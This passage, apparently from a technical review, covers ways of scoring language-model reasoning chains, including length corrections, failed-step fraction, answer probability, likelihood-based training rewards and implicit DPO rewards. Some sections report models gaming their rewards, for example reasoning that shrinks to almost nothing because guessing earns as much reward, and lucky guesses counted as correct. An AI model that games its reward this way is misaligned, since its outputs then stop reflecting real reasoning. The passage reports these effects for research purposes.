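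However, truncation does not explain the general pattern. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong even among those that finished well within the limit. The trend appeared in models trained by imitation and was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers also pooled problems of different difficulty.

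Comparing chains within the same question gives better evidence. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond. They excluded questions whose chains were all correct or all incorrect, and subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness before correlating the two. Shorter chains were more accurate for most of the models, especially on harder mathematics problems.

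### Failed steps as a better predictor

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a proxy for the number of dead ends in a chain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph with one node per reasoning step, and mark the steps in abandoned attempts as failed. The *failed-step fraction* is the number of failed steps divided by the total number of steps. If three of a chain's ten steps belong to abandoned attempts, its fraction is 0.3. A failed step isn't necessarily wrong, and a chain with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

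A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models in both subjects, while the association with length was not as consistent. The fraction also worked better than length for choosing a chain. On the 2025 AIME, picking the chain with the lowest fraction out of 64 raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. Picking the shortest chain usually helped less, and it did not help GPT-OSS-120B. On a set of hard older competition problems, picking the shortest chain from the Qwen models reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that those problems were in Qwen's training data.

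They describe the selection test as causal evidence, but choosing among finished chains does not change the chains, so the test is another way to measure a correlation. An editing experiment comes closer to causal evidence. They took 80 incorrect chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They compared these continuations with ones generated after the branch was removed or replaced with a short summary.

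| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch always helped, which suggests that a model's failed attempts make its later reasoning worse. A short summary of the branch (third row) lowered accuracy almost as much as the full branch did, so in that case the drop came from the content rather than the length.

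The study still has two weaknesses. All the edited chains had ended in wrong answers, so cutting almost any late part might have helped. Removing an equally long stretch of successful steps would have been a useful comparison. The statistical models also include only one predictor at a time, so they do not show how much the failed-step fraction improves prediction once length is known.

### Whether the correction removes too much

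If confusion makes chains long, then length partly measures confusion, and correcting for length removes some of what a good score should detect. When a model abandons a wrong approach and starts again, the same confusion makes it write more tokens, have lower confidence and be more likely to answer incorrectly.

A simple calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the log length of a chain is the sum of confusion $Z$ and verbosity $V$, which are unrelated, and a score measures confusion perfectly, so that $s=-Z$. After the regression on length, the correlation between what is left of the score and the original score is

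$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)+\operatorname{Var}(V)}},$$

the square root of the share of the variation in length that comes from verbosity. If that share is a half, the correlation is 0.71. If it is a tenth, the correlation is 0.32, and a perfect measure of confusion would look close to useless.

Several findings suggest that incorrect chains are more confused, not just longer. In the audit, incorrect chains used words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" more often than correct ones, at 6.7 against 5.8 per thousand tokens on MATH500 and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at such words and recovers over about 50 tokens. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer the best explanation for a set of observations, compared chains at the same percentage of their length. Incorrect chains had more unresolved contradictions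 from the first steps, and more uncertainty and backtracking around the midpoint.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length, model and question together. On one set of puzzles, wrong attempts had 0.44 more hedging words per thousand characters than correct ones, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.69. On a second task, the estimate was larger but far too uncertain to establish a difference. The rate of self-correction did not differ reliably between wrong and correct attempts on either task.

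The objection is therefore plausible, and it changes what a length-removed AUROC of 0.5 means. Such a result shows that the score adds nothing to length in predicting correctness, at least in the form the regression allows, but the score may still be related to the reasoning. That possibility matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the score as evidence of how well a model reasons. It hardly matters for choosing among chains, since counting tokens would work as well with almost no computation.

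### An experiment that could settle it

Confusion and length occur together in naturally written chains, so more regressions on those chains will not separate their effects. Researchers would have to edit the chains to change one while holding the other fixed, and then have the model score the edited versions.

| Edit to a sound chain | If the score tracks reasoning | If the score tracks length |
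|---|---|---|
| Add harmless sentences | Little change | Falls |
| Replace some steps with flawed ones of equal length | Falls | Little change |

Braun and colleagues tried the first kind of edit, adding irrelevant filler to the reasoning while keeping the question and answer the same. The second kind is harder to do well because a model tends to give a low probability to text it would not have written, so editing the chain could by itself lower the score. A control version, with some steps reworded but still sound, would show how much of the drop comes from editing alone.

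A second check would pair a correct and an incorrect chain of nearly equal length for the same question, which avoids using edited text. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) uses a related design to compare ways of shortening reasoning, matching runs of the same question at equal amounts of reasoning. For scores based on a minimum, researchers could also use the same number of tokens from each chain, which removes the advantage that short chains get by chance. Those tokens should come from the end, since Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens do not predict which chain will be correct.

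Such a study would need many more questions than the audit, in which 31 of 200 were mixed. At that rate, collecting 300 mixed questions would take about 1,900 problems of similar difficulty, and not all 300 would yield a pair of matching length.

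## Scoring a chain by how probable it makes the right answer

A chain's likelihood is the chance that the model writes that chain. Researchers can instead take the reasoning as given and measure how likely the model is to state the right answer next. If the chain $y$ consists of reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $a$, its probability has two factors:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,z).$$

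The *answer probability* leaves out the first factor and puts the known right answer $a^*$ in place of the chain's own answer:

$$\pi(a^*\mid x,z).$$

A long or unusual piece of reasoning can have a very low likelihood and still make the right answer almost certain. The table's last column adds invented answer probabilities to the running example.

| Chain | Its answer | Total log-likelihood | Probability of 1/4 after its reasoning |
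|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 1/4 | −6.0 | 0.95 |
| B (cancels the sixes) | 1/4 | −5.0 | 0.95 |
| C (slips at the last halving) | 1/5 | −10.0 | 0.04 |
| D (16 into 64 three times) | 1/3 | −4.8 | 0.02 |

With answer labels, the answer probability has an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.50 for total log-likelihood. This is nearly automatic, because a chain that reaches 1/4 makes 1/4 the obvious thing to write next. With chain labels, the AUROC drops to 0.83 because the invalid chain B ties with the valid chain A.

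The score also needs a reference answer. Chain C may make the answer 1/5 as probable as chain A makes the answer 1/4, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell which probability is a good sign. The score can therefore help to evaluate or train a model on solved problems, but it cannot be used to choose among answers to a new question.

The score also depends on how the reference answer is written. After reasoning that leads to "0.25", a model may assign a low probability to "1/4". *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) addresses this by letting the model write its own answer and then measuring how probable the reference answer is given that answer, so that an equivalent answer still gets credit.

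### The potential of a partial chain

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, apply the same idea to unfinished reasoning. The *potential* of a partial chain is the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there:

$$\mathrm{pot}(z_{<t})=P(a=a^*\mid x,z_{<t}).$$

The potential starts as the model's accuracy on the question, before it has written anything, and ends as the answer probability when the reasoning is complete. The researchers estimated it at points in between by having the model continue 128 times from each point and counting the right answers. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.04 when the true potential is 0.5.

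They prove that the average potential of chains that end correctly never falls as the chains get longer. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Of the chains that eventually succeed, 80% took the better step, so their average potential rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average over all chains is still 0.5. The rise comes from looking only at successful chains and would occur even if every step were a coin toss, so it isn't evidence of sound reasoning.

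The potential changes much less smoothly in individual chains. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, kept the correct ones, and left out problems that the model always solved. They split each chain into 20 parts and recorded how often its potential showed certain patterns.

| Model | Never drops by over 10 points in one part | Drops by at least 30 points | Rises by over 40 points in one part | Still below 5% just before the end |
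|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Some of the sharp rises follow a real insight. On a problem about the dimensions of a box, the potential of Qwen2.5-7B rose when the model identified a symmetry and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. But it also rose at a simple arithmetic step that the model often gets wrong and, in another problem, at the word "corresponding". Bachmann and colleagues call these harder-to-explain rises *reasoning jumps*.

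The potential can also fall without a mistake, as it did in the box problem when the model tried a standard inequality that is true but gives too weak a bound. Many continuations from that point never reached the right answer. Potential measures how useful a step is to one particular model, so a valid step can lower it and an invalid one, such as cancelling the sixes, can raise it.

A potential that stays near zero until the end often indicates a lucky guess. In one chain from Qwen3-0.6B, nothing in the reasoning supports the final answer of 80, and its text includes an acknowledgement of this. Chains with such late rises were common for the small Qwen2.5 models on AIME but made up less than 2% of correct chains on MATH-500. Potential can therefore identify some guesses that are labelled correct because their final answers are right. It would miss chain B, because cancelling the sixes reliably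 leads to 1/4. It could also wrongly flag a chain whose decisive step comes in its last twentieth. The link between late rises and guessing is based on the researchers' reading of examples.

Partial chains can also help other models. Giving Qwen3-0.6B as little as the first 20% of a chain from Qwen3-32B clearly improved its accuracy on AIME 2025. Partial chains from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family, also helped.

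Scoring a chain by how probable it makes its own final answer, rather than the right answer, would remove the need for a reference. Bachmann and colleagues call this score *stability*. In their examples, correct chains were not reliably more stable than incorrect ones, since a model can settle on a wrong answer early.

### Answer probability as a training reward

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares several rewards based on the reference answer, using two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters.

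| Reward | Value for reasoning $z$ |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 if an answer sampled after $z$ matches $a^*$, otherwise 0 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$ |
| Mean token probability (similar to RLPR) | average probability of the tokens in $a^*$ |
| Log-probability | $\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$ |
| Mean log-probability | $\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$ divided by the length of $a^*$ |
| Group log-probability (JEPO) | log of the average $\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$ over the chains sampled for a question |

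The plain probability of the right answer equals the pass-or-fail reward averaged over many answers sampled after the same reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that using this probability directly never gives a noisier training signal than sampling one answer and checking it, provided that only one exact string counts as right.

On problems with short answers, the choice of reward hardly affected accuracy when the model always took the most probable next token, but it mattered a great deal when the model sampled from its distribution. Each cell below gives accuracy without sampling, then with sampling.

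| Model and problems | Pass or fail | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 42.7% / 41.4% | 44.2% / 41.4% | 43.3% / 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 55.9% / 55.4% | 56.5% / 53.3% | 56.8% / 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepScaleR | 28.6% / 28.5% | 31.8% / 28.5% | 32.4% / 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepScaleR | 38.3% / 38.6% | 38.7% / 36.8% | 37.9% / 25.8% |

The results are averages over two training runs, so differences of about one point mean little. The log-probability reward lowered sampled accuracy by 7 to 13 points compared with the pass-or-fail reward, but it made the models much less confident in wrong answers. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the right answer was 2.2 after training with the log-probability reward and 13.9 after training with the pass-or-fail reward.

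The logarithm explains the difference. If one chain gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, their rewards differ by only 0.0099 with plain probability but by 4.6 with log-probability. A model trained on log-probability learns to give every plausible answer some probability, which makes its sampled answers less accurate.

Plain probability doesn't work as a reward for long answers. If one chain gives a 200-token reference proof a mean log-probability of −1.1 per token and a better chain gives it −1.0, the probabilities of the whole proof are about $10^{-96}$ and $10^{-87}$. Both rewards are effectively zero, so the model learns nothing from the difference. The log-probabilities of the whole proof are −220 and −200, which are far enough apart for the model to learn from.

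### Chains that shrink during training

The results on long proofs are less encouraging than they first look. These are the figures for Llama-3.2-3B on NuminaProof, a set of theorems with written proofs.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the reference proof | Length of the reasoning in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
| Probability reward | −1.286 | 470 |
| Log-probability reward | −1.112 | 9 |
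| Imitation of the proofs, no reasoning | −1.113 | 5 |

The log-probability reward did as well as imitation because it had almost turned into imitation. Training on this reward reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable, and it also directly raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever reasoning the model wrote. Once the reasoning was gone, only this direct effect remained. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted the reference proofs, so it doesn't show whether they could write valid ones.

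To find out why the reasoning shrank, the researchers sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama model. Among chains for the same question, longer ones tended to give the reference proof a lower log-probability. Across all questions pooled together, the correlation between length and log-probability was close to zero and slightly positive. Algorithms like GRPO compare chains for the same question, so the within-question pattern pushes the model towards shorter reasoning.

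On MATH, the reasoning also became shorter at first under the log-probability reward, then recovered, ending at 299 tokens for Llama compared with 327 before training. The length did not dip under the plain-probability reward, for which the within-question correlation was slightly positive. The researchers cannot fully explain the recovery. One of their suggestions is that a long answer, unlike a short one, gives the model room to reason internally while writing it.

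Attempts to keep the reasoning long did not make it useful. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, or for writing too few tokens, preserved the length but lowered the log-probability of the right answer. Training the model beforehand to predict answers that follow its own reasoning kept the length at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result only matched imitation. According to the paper, earlier work with the JEPO reward eventually beat imitation on long answers, after about ten times as much training.

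Other rewards can cause the same collapse. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model learned during reinforcement learning that guessing a label earned at least as much reward as reasoning first, and its reasoning shrank to almost nothing after about 70 steps. NOVER, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, counteracts this with a factor that favours longer reasoning. It ranks the chains in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer, adjusted by that factor. Ranking also avoids the problem of vanishing probabilities.

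### Truncating and swapping the reasoning

A high answer probability does not prove that the model used the reasoning, because it may have settled on the answer beforehand. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests for this in DeepSeek-R1 by interrupting the reasoning, forcing the model to answer at once, and checking whether the answer is already probable. If the model settled on the answer early, the rest of the reasoning is called *performative*.

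Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ran this test on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained on GSM8K, some by imitation and some by RLVR. After each tenth of a model's reasoning, they measured the probability of its final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This probability rose towards the end in nearly all the models, so most answers were not settled at the start. The exceptions were some Gemma checkpoints from partway through imitation training.

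They also replaced the reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the same model had written for a different question. Matching the length tests whether the model merely benefits from having more tokens to compute with. The answer's probability fell by an average of 0.90 in one RLVR run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.69 in one of Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in one of Gemma-3-1B. In one of the exceptional Gemma checkpoints, it fell by only 0.05.

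These results are good evidence that the answer depends on the content of the reasoning, but not that the steps are valid. GSM8K solutions usually state the result in their last line, so a model that just copied the last number would pass both tests. Chain B would probably pass them too, since 1/4 becomes likely only after the sixes are removed, and reasoning from another question would not lead to it. A more demanding test would change one intermediate step and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

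### Inferring which steps are true

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, use answer probability to judge the steps themselves. They attach a label to each step, true or false, and look for the set of labels $v$ that maximizes

$$\pi(v\mid x,z)\,\pi(a^*\mid x,z,v).$$

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels, and the second is the probability of the right answer given those labels. For chain C, suppose that labeling every step true has a probability of 0.30 and leaves 1/4 with a probability of 0.04, for a product of 0.012. Labeling only the last halving false might have a probability of 0.10 but raise the probability of 1/4 to 0.50, for a product of 0.05. The second set of labels has the higher product, and it correctly locates the error.

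A chain with $N$ steps has $2^N$ possible sets of labels, which is too many to try when the chain is long. The method, *Veracity Search*, therefore starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It keeps every flip that raises the product and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor solutions.

Kim and colleagues tested the search on chains in which they had falsified about half the steps. The table shows the average share of steps that Qwen3-8B labelled correctly. The baselines prompted the same model to label the steps and also gave it the right answer.

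| Problems | Best baseline | Veracity Search |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic puzzles) | 69.2% | 94.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 59.0% | 93.1% |
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 75.1% |

The gain is small on GSM8K, probably because knowing that a calculation is wrong is not enough to find the right number, whereas a false yes-or-no statement can be corrected by reversing it.

The search requires the right answer, but its labels can be used to train a model to judge steps without it. After training on labels for 5,000 ProntoQA chains, Qwen3-8B labelled about 95% of steps correctly without seeing the answer, even in puzzles longer or shorter than those in its training data. Reversing the statements it marked as false raised the accuracy of the final answers on the longest puzzles from 52% to 81%. Unlike answer probability, this kind of score could help choose among chains for a new question.

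This method comes closer to measuring validity than the others, but it can still favour invalid steps that happen to lead to the right answer. In chain B, cancelling the sixes does give 1/4, so the known answer counts in favour of calling that invalid step true. Only the first factor, the model's own judgement of the step, can count against the step.

The errors in these tests were also easier to spot than natural ones. Many of the falsified statements have odd wording, such as "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", so a trained model could learn to recognize the wording instead of checking the logic. Kim and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the method also works on natural errors, but say this needs broader testing.

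## Reward defined as a likelihood ratio between two models

The implicit reward can score chains for a new question because, unlike answer probability, it does not require the correct answer. It compares each chain's probability under the post-trained model with its probability under the reference model. A chain scores well if post-training made it more probable, even if it is still improbable.

### Derivation from the DPO objective

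DPO starts from a goal that earlier methods pursued with reinforcement learning. The model $\pi$ should earn a high reward $r$ without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this problem has an exact solution:

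$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal model multiplies each chain's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible chain. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

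Training on pairs uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the DPO loss is the usual pairwise loss for reward models with $\hat r$ in place of $r$.

The same algebra applies to RLVR with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If training reached the optimum, the implicit reward of every chain with a right answer would exceed that of every chain with a wrong one by the full value of the pass-or-fail reward, so the AUROC with answer labels would be 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and even at the optimum a lucky guess would get the same implicit reward as a sound derivation.

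Because $\beta\log Z(x)$ is missing, the size of an implicit reward depends on the question as well as the chain, which matters when comparing different questions. With $\beta=1$ and a reward of 1 for a right answer, a correct chain at the optimum has an implicit reward of 0.84 on a question that the reference model gets right 10% of the time, but only 0.07 on one that it gets right 90% of the time, because correct chains already have most of the probability on the second question and can gain little more.

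### What dividing by the reference model removes

A token that is equally improbable under both models adds nothing to the implicit reward. The division therefore removes what made the chain improbable under both, such as rare words and large numbers, along with most of the effect of length. In the running example, the implicit reward with $\beta=1$ is the difference between the two totals.

| Chain | Total, post-trained model | Total, reference model | Implicit reward | Change in probability |
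|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | −6.0 | −9.0 | +3.0 | × 20 |
| B (cancels the sixes) | −5.0 | −5.5 | +0.5 | × 1.6 |
| C (slips at the last halving) | −10.0 | −11.0 | +1.0 | × 2.7 |
| D (16 into 64 three times) | −4.8 | −4.5 | −0.3 | × 0.74 |

Chain D has the highest likelihood of the four, but it is the only one that post-training made less probable, so it has the lowest implicit reward. The implicit reward's AUROC is 0.75 with answer labels, because B and C are the only misordered pair, and 1.00 with chain labels, because A has a higher reward than all the others. These numbers are invented and show only that the implicit reward can rank chains very differently from the likelihood.

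Dividing the two likelihoods does not remove changes that post-training made for reasons unrelated to correctness. If training made the word "wait" more probable everywhere, every "wait" raises a chain's implicit reward. Length can still affect the reward in this way, since 100 tokens that each became 1% more probable add about 1.0 to the log-ratio.

### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking accuracy compares the likelihoods of the two chains in a pair, while reward accuracy compares their rewards. For the implicit reward, the two are linked by

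$$\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}=\frac{\hat r(x,y^{+})-\hat r(x,y^{-})}{\beta}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}.$$

The correct chain becomes more likely than the incorrect one only when its lead in reward, divided by $\beta$, is larger than its initial deficit in log-likelihood under the reference model.

The reference model gave chain D a log-likelihood 4.5 higher than chain A's. Training has reduced that gap to 1.2, so the model is still about 3.3 times as likely to write D as A. The implicit reward, however, is 3.3 higher for A than for D, and the pair counts as correctly ranked. The DPO loss for the pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.04, so further training on it would do little to close the remaining likelihood gap.

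Over all the pairs in the example, reward accuracy is higher than ranking accuracy with either kind of label (0.75 against 0.50 with answer labels, and 1.00 against 0.33 with chain labels). A DPO-trained model can therefore have high reward accuracy and much lower ranking accuracy. Software that scores finished chains can use the reward, but sampling alone produces chains in proportion to their likelihood.

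### Learning to check answers without learning to produce them

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to new kinds of data compared with training on an explicit reward function. Razin and colleagues studied a closely related question by comparing implicit reward models with explicit ones, the usual kind, which have an added layer that outputs the score. Both can be trained from the same language model with the same pairs and loss. Yet earlier studies had found that implicit reward models tend to rank new outputs less accurately.

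One proposed reason is that an implicit reward model has a harder job. Raising the reward of a correct output also raises its probability, so the model might have to learn to solve problems in order to check solutions. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not. Let $\mathcal C(x)$ be the set of correct outputs for a question. They show that an implicit reward model can give every correct output a lead of at least $\delta$ over every incorrect one even if

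$$\pi(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal C(x)\mid x).$$

The proof constructs such a model. It multiplies the reference probability of every correct output by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves those of incorrect outputs unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling lowers them all by the same factor, so it does not affect the lead.

Suppose $\beta=1$, $\delta=2$, and the reference model produces a correct output once in a million attempts. The factor is $e^2\approx 7.4$, so the new model still succeeds only about once in 135,000 attempts, even though its implicit reward perfectly separates correct from incorrect outputs.

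The bound is weak when $\delta$ is large compared with $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in most of the experiments, a lead of 2 allows the probability to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. But perfect reward accuracy requires only some positive lead, and a lead of 0.01 allows a factor of only 2.7. The theorem proves only that such a model exists, so experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds one.

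Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward model's accuracy was 0.993 and the explicit one's was 0.980. The implicit model produced no valid routes when it had to write one for each of the 1,200 networks, which suggests a success rate below about 0.3%.

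The outputs in this task are answers without reasoning, but a result on math problems suggests the same thing. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an implicit reward model on correct and incorrect solutions, using several losses. The version trained with the DPO loss was the best at choosing among solutions when used alone, but its own accuracy at solving MATH500 problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. The only version whose accuracy rose, to 46.6%, was the worst at choosing.

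### Dependence on particular words

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to the way training on one output affects the scores of others. For an explicit reward model, suppose that only the added layer changes during training. One small update on a pair then changes the reward of some other output $\bar y$, for a question $\bar x$, in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y^{+}}-h_{x,y^{-}}\big\rangle,$$

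where $h$ is the model's internal representation of a question and output, and the brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. The reward rises if the new output resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one. Such representations often reflect meaning, so a paraphrase can benefit even if it shares no words with the original.

An implicit reward also depends on which tokens the outputs contain, because the probabilities of all tokens that could fill the same position sum to one. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with one of four tokens and is updated once on a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no". The update raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same small amount.

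| Answer | Probability before | Relative change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| no (rejected) | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The reward of "certainly" falls, although it means the same as "yes", because the probabilities must add up to 1 and "yes" gains more than "no" loses. "Certainly" and "never" fall by the same amount, so the update does not help rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If outputs are one token long and the internal representations stay fixed, an implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that were not among its training outputs. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations place similar meanings close together.

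Full training changes the representations too, so the researchers also tested the prediction on real models. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each, such as "A truthful reply is yes". Both types of reward model had perfect accuracy on those wordings. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models' accuracy was about 0.02.

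An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models were systematically wrong. The choice of wordings may have contributed, because the agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing answers in the training data ("My judgement: no" and "My judgement: never"). The test shows how badly a model can fail when it relies on tokens, but data with only eight wordings are an extreme case.

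A broader experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between chat responses, and others on RewardMATH, which pairs correct with incorrect solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the chat responses. The table gives reward accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Math-trained, explicit | Math-trained, implicit |
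|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

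Among the chat-trained models, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on all four versions of UltraFeedback, including the original responses. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both types by almost the same amount (0.065 and 0.067), and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. These drops do not support Razin and colleagues' conclusion that explicit models are more robust to changes of wording. The researchers reply that ordinary test examples also express familiar content in new words, so a model that relies on tokens should do worse on them too. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of wording hard to distinguish from a general difference in accuracy.

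The math-trained models provide stronger evidence. On RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit models both separated correct from incorrect solutions with an accuracy of 0.97. On mathematics problems from RewardBench, a separate collection, the explicit models reached 0.988, but the implicit models were close to chance at 0.515.

Another kind of reward model prompts the language model to judge whether an output is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on RewardMATH, it had an accuracy of 0.918 on the RewardBench mathematics problems. Its reward also comes from a token probability, so the weakness of the likelihood ratio seems to come from scoring the tokens of the output itself. Leaving out the reference model didn't help in the one model on which the researchers tried it.

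Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones in some tests on a different subject from their training data. Implicit models trained on chat scored 0.737 on RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit ones were near chance, and they also did better on code. Razin and colleagues do not explain these results. The implicit models trained on chat also separated correct from incorrect mathematics on RewardBench far better than those trained on mathematics, so there is no simple rule about which type of reward or training data will transfer.

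### Step scores without step labels

The log-ratio of a chain is a sum over its tokens, so software can divide it into one score per step. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that this turns any implicit reward model into a process reward model without labels for the steps. Let $q_t$ be the implicit reward accumulated up to token $t$:

$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

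The score of a step is the amount by which $q_t$ changes over that step. Their main proposition states that

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

$q_t$ is exactly the average implicit reward over the chains that the reference model could complete from token $t$, using an average that favours high values. This holds because the quantity inside the brackets is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole chain. The ratio for the tokens up to $t$ is fixed, and the ratio for the rest averages 1, since multiplying each ratio by its reference probability gives $\pi$'s probabilities, which add up to 1.

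The average $q_t$ lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum. For two equally likely continuations with implicit rewards of 0 and 2, and $\beta=1$, $q_t$ is 1.43. Yuan and colleagues saw this as an advantage over methods that sample continuations from each step. Counting a step as good if any continuation succeeds is too generous, and using the share that succeed is too harsh when the model is weak.

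The proposition holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because it only relates the implicit reward of a partial chain to the implicit rewards of complete chains. Neither has to reflect correctness. If the implicit reward of complete chains is a poor guide to correctness, $q_t$ will be too.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by best-of-N selection on MATH500, scoring each solution by its weakest step. Three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generated the solutions, and the results below are averages over those models and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

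| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 39.1% |
| Log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd (labels each step by sampling continuations) | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward, trained with a pass-or-fail loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit reward, trained with the DPO loss | 50.4% |

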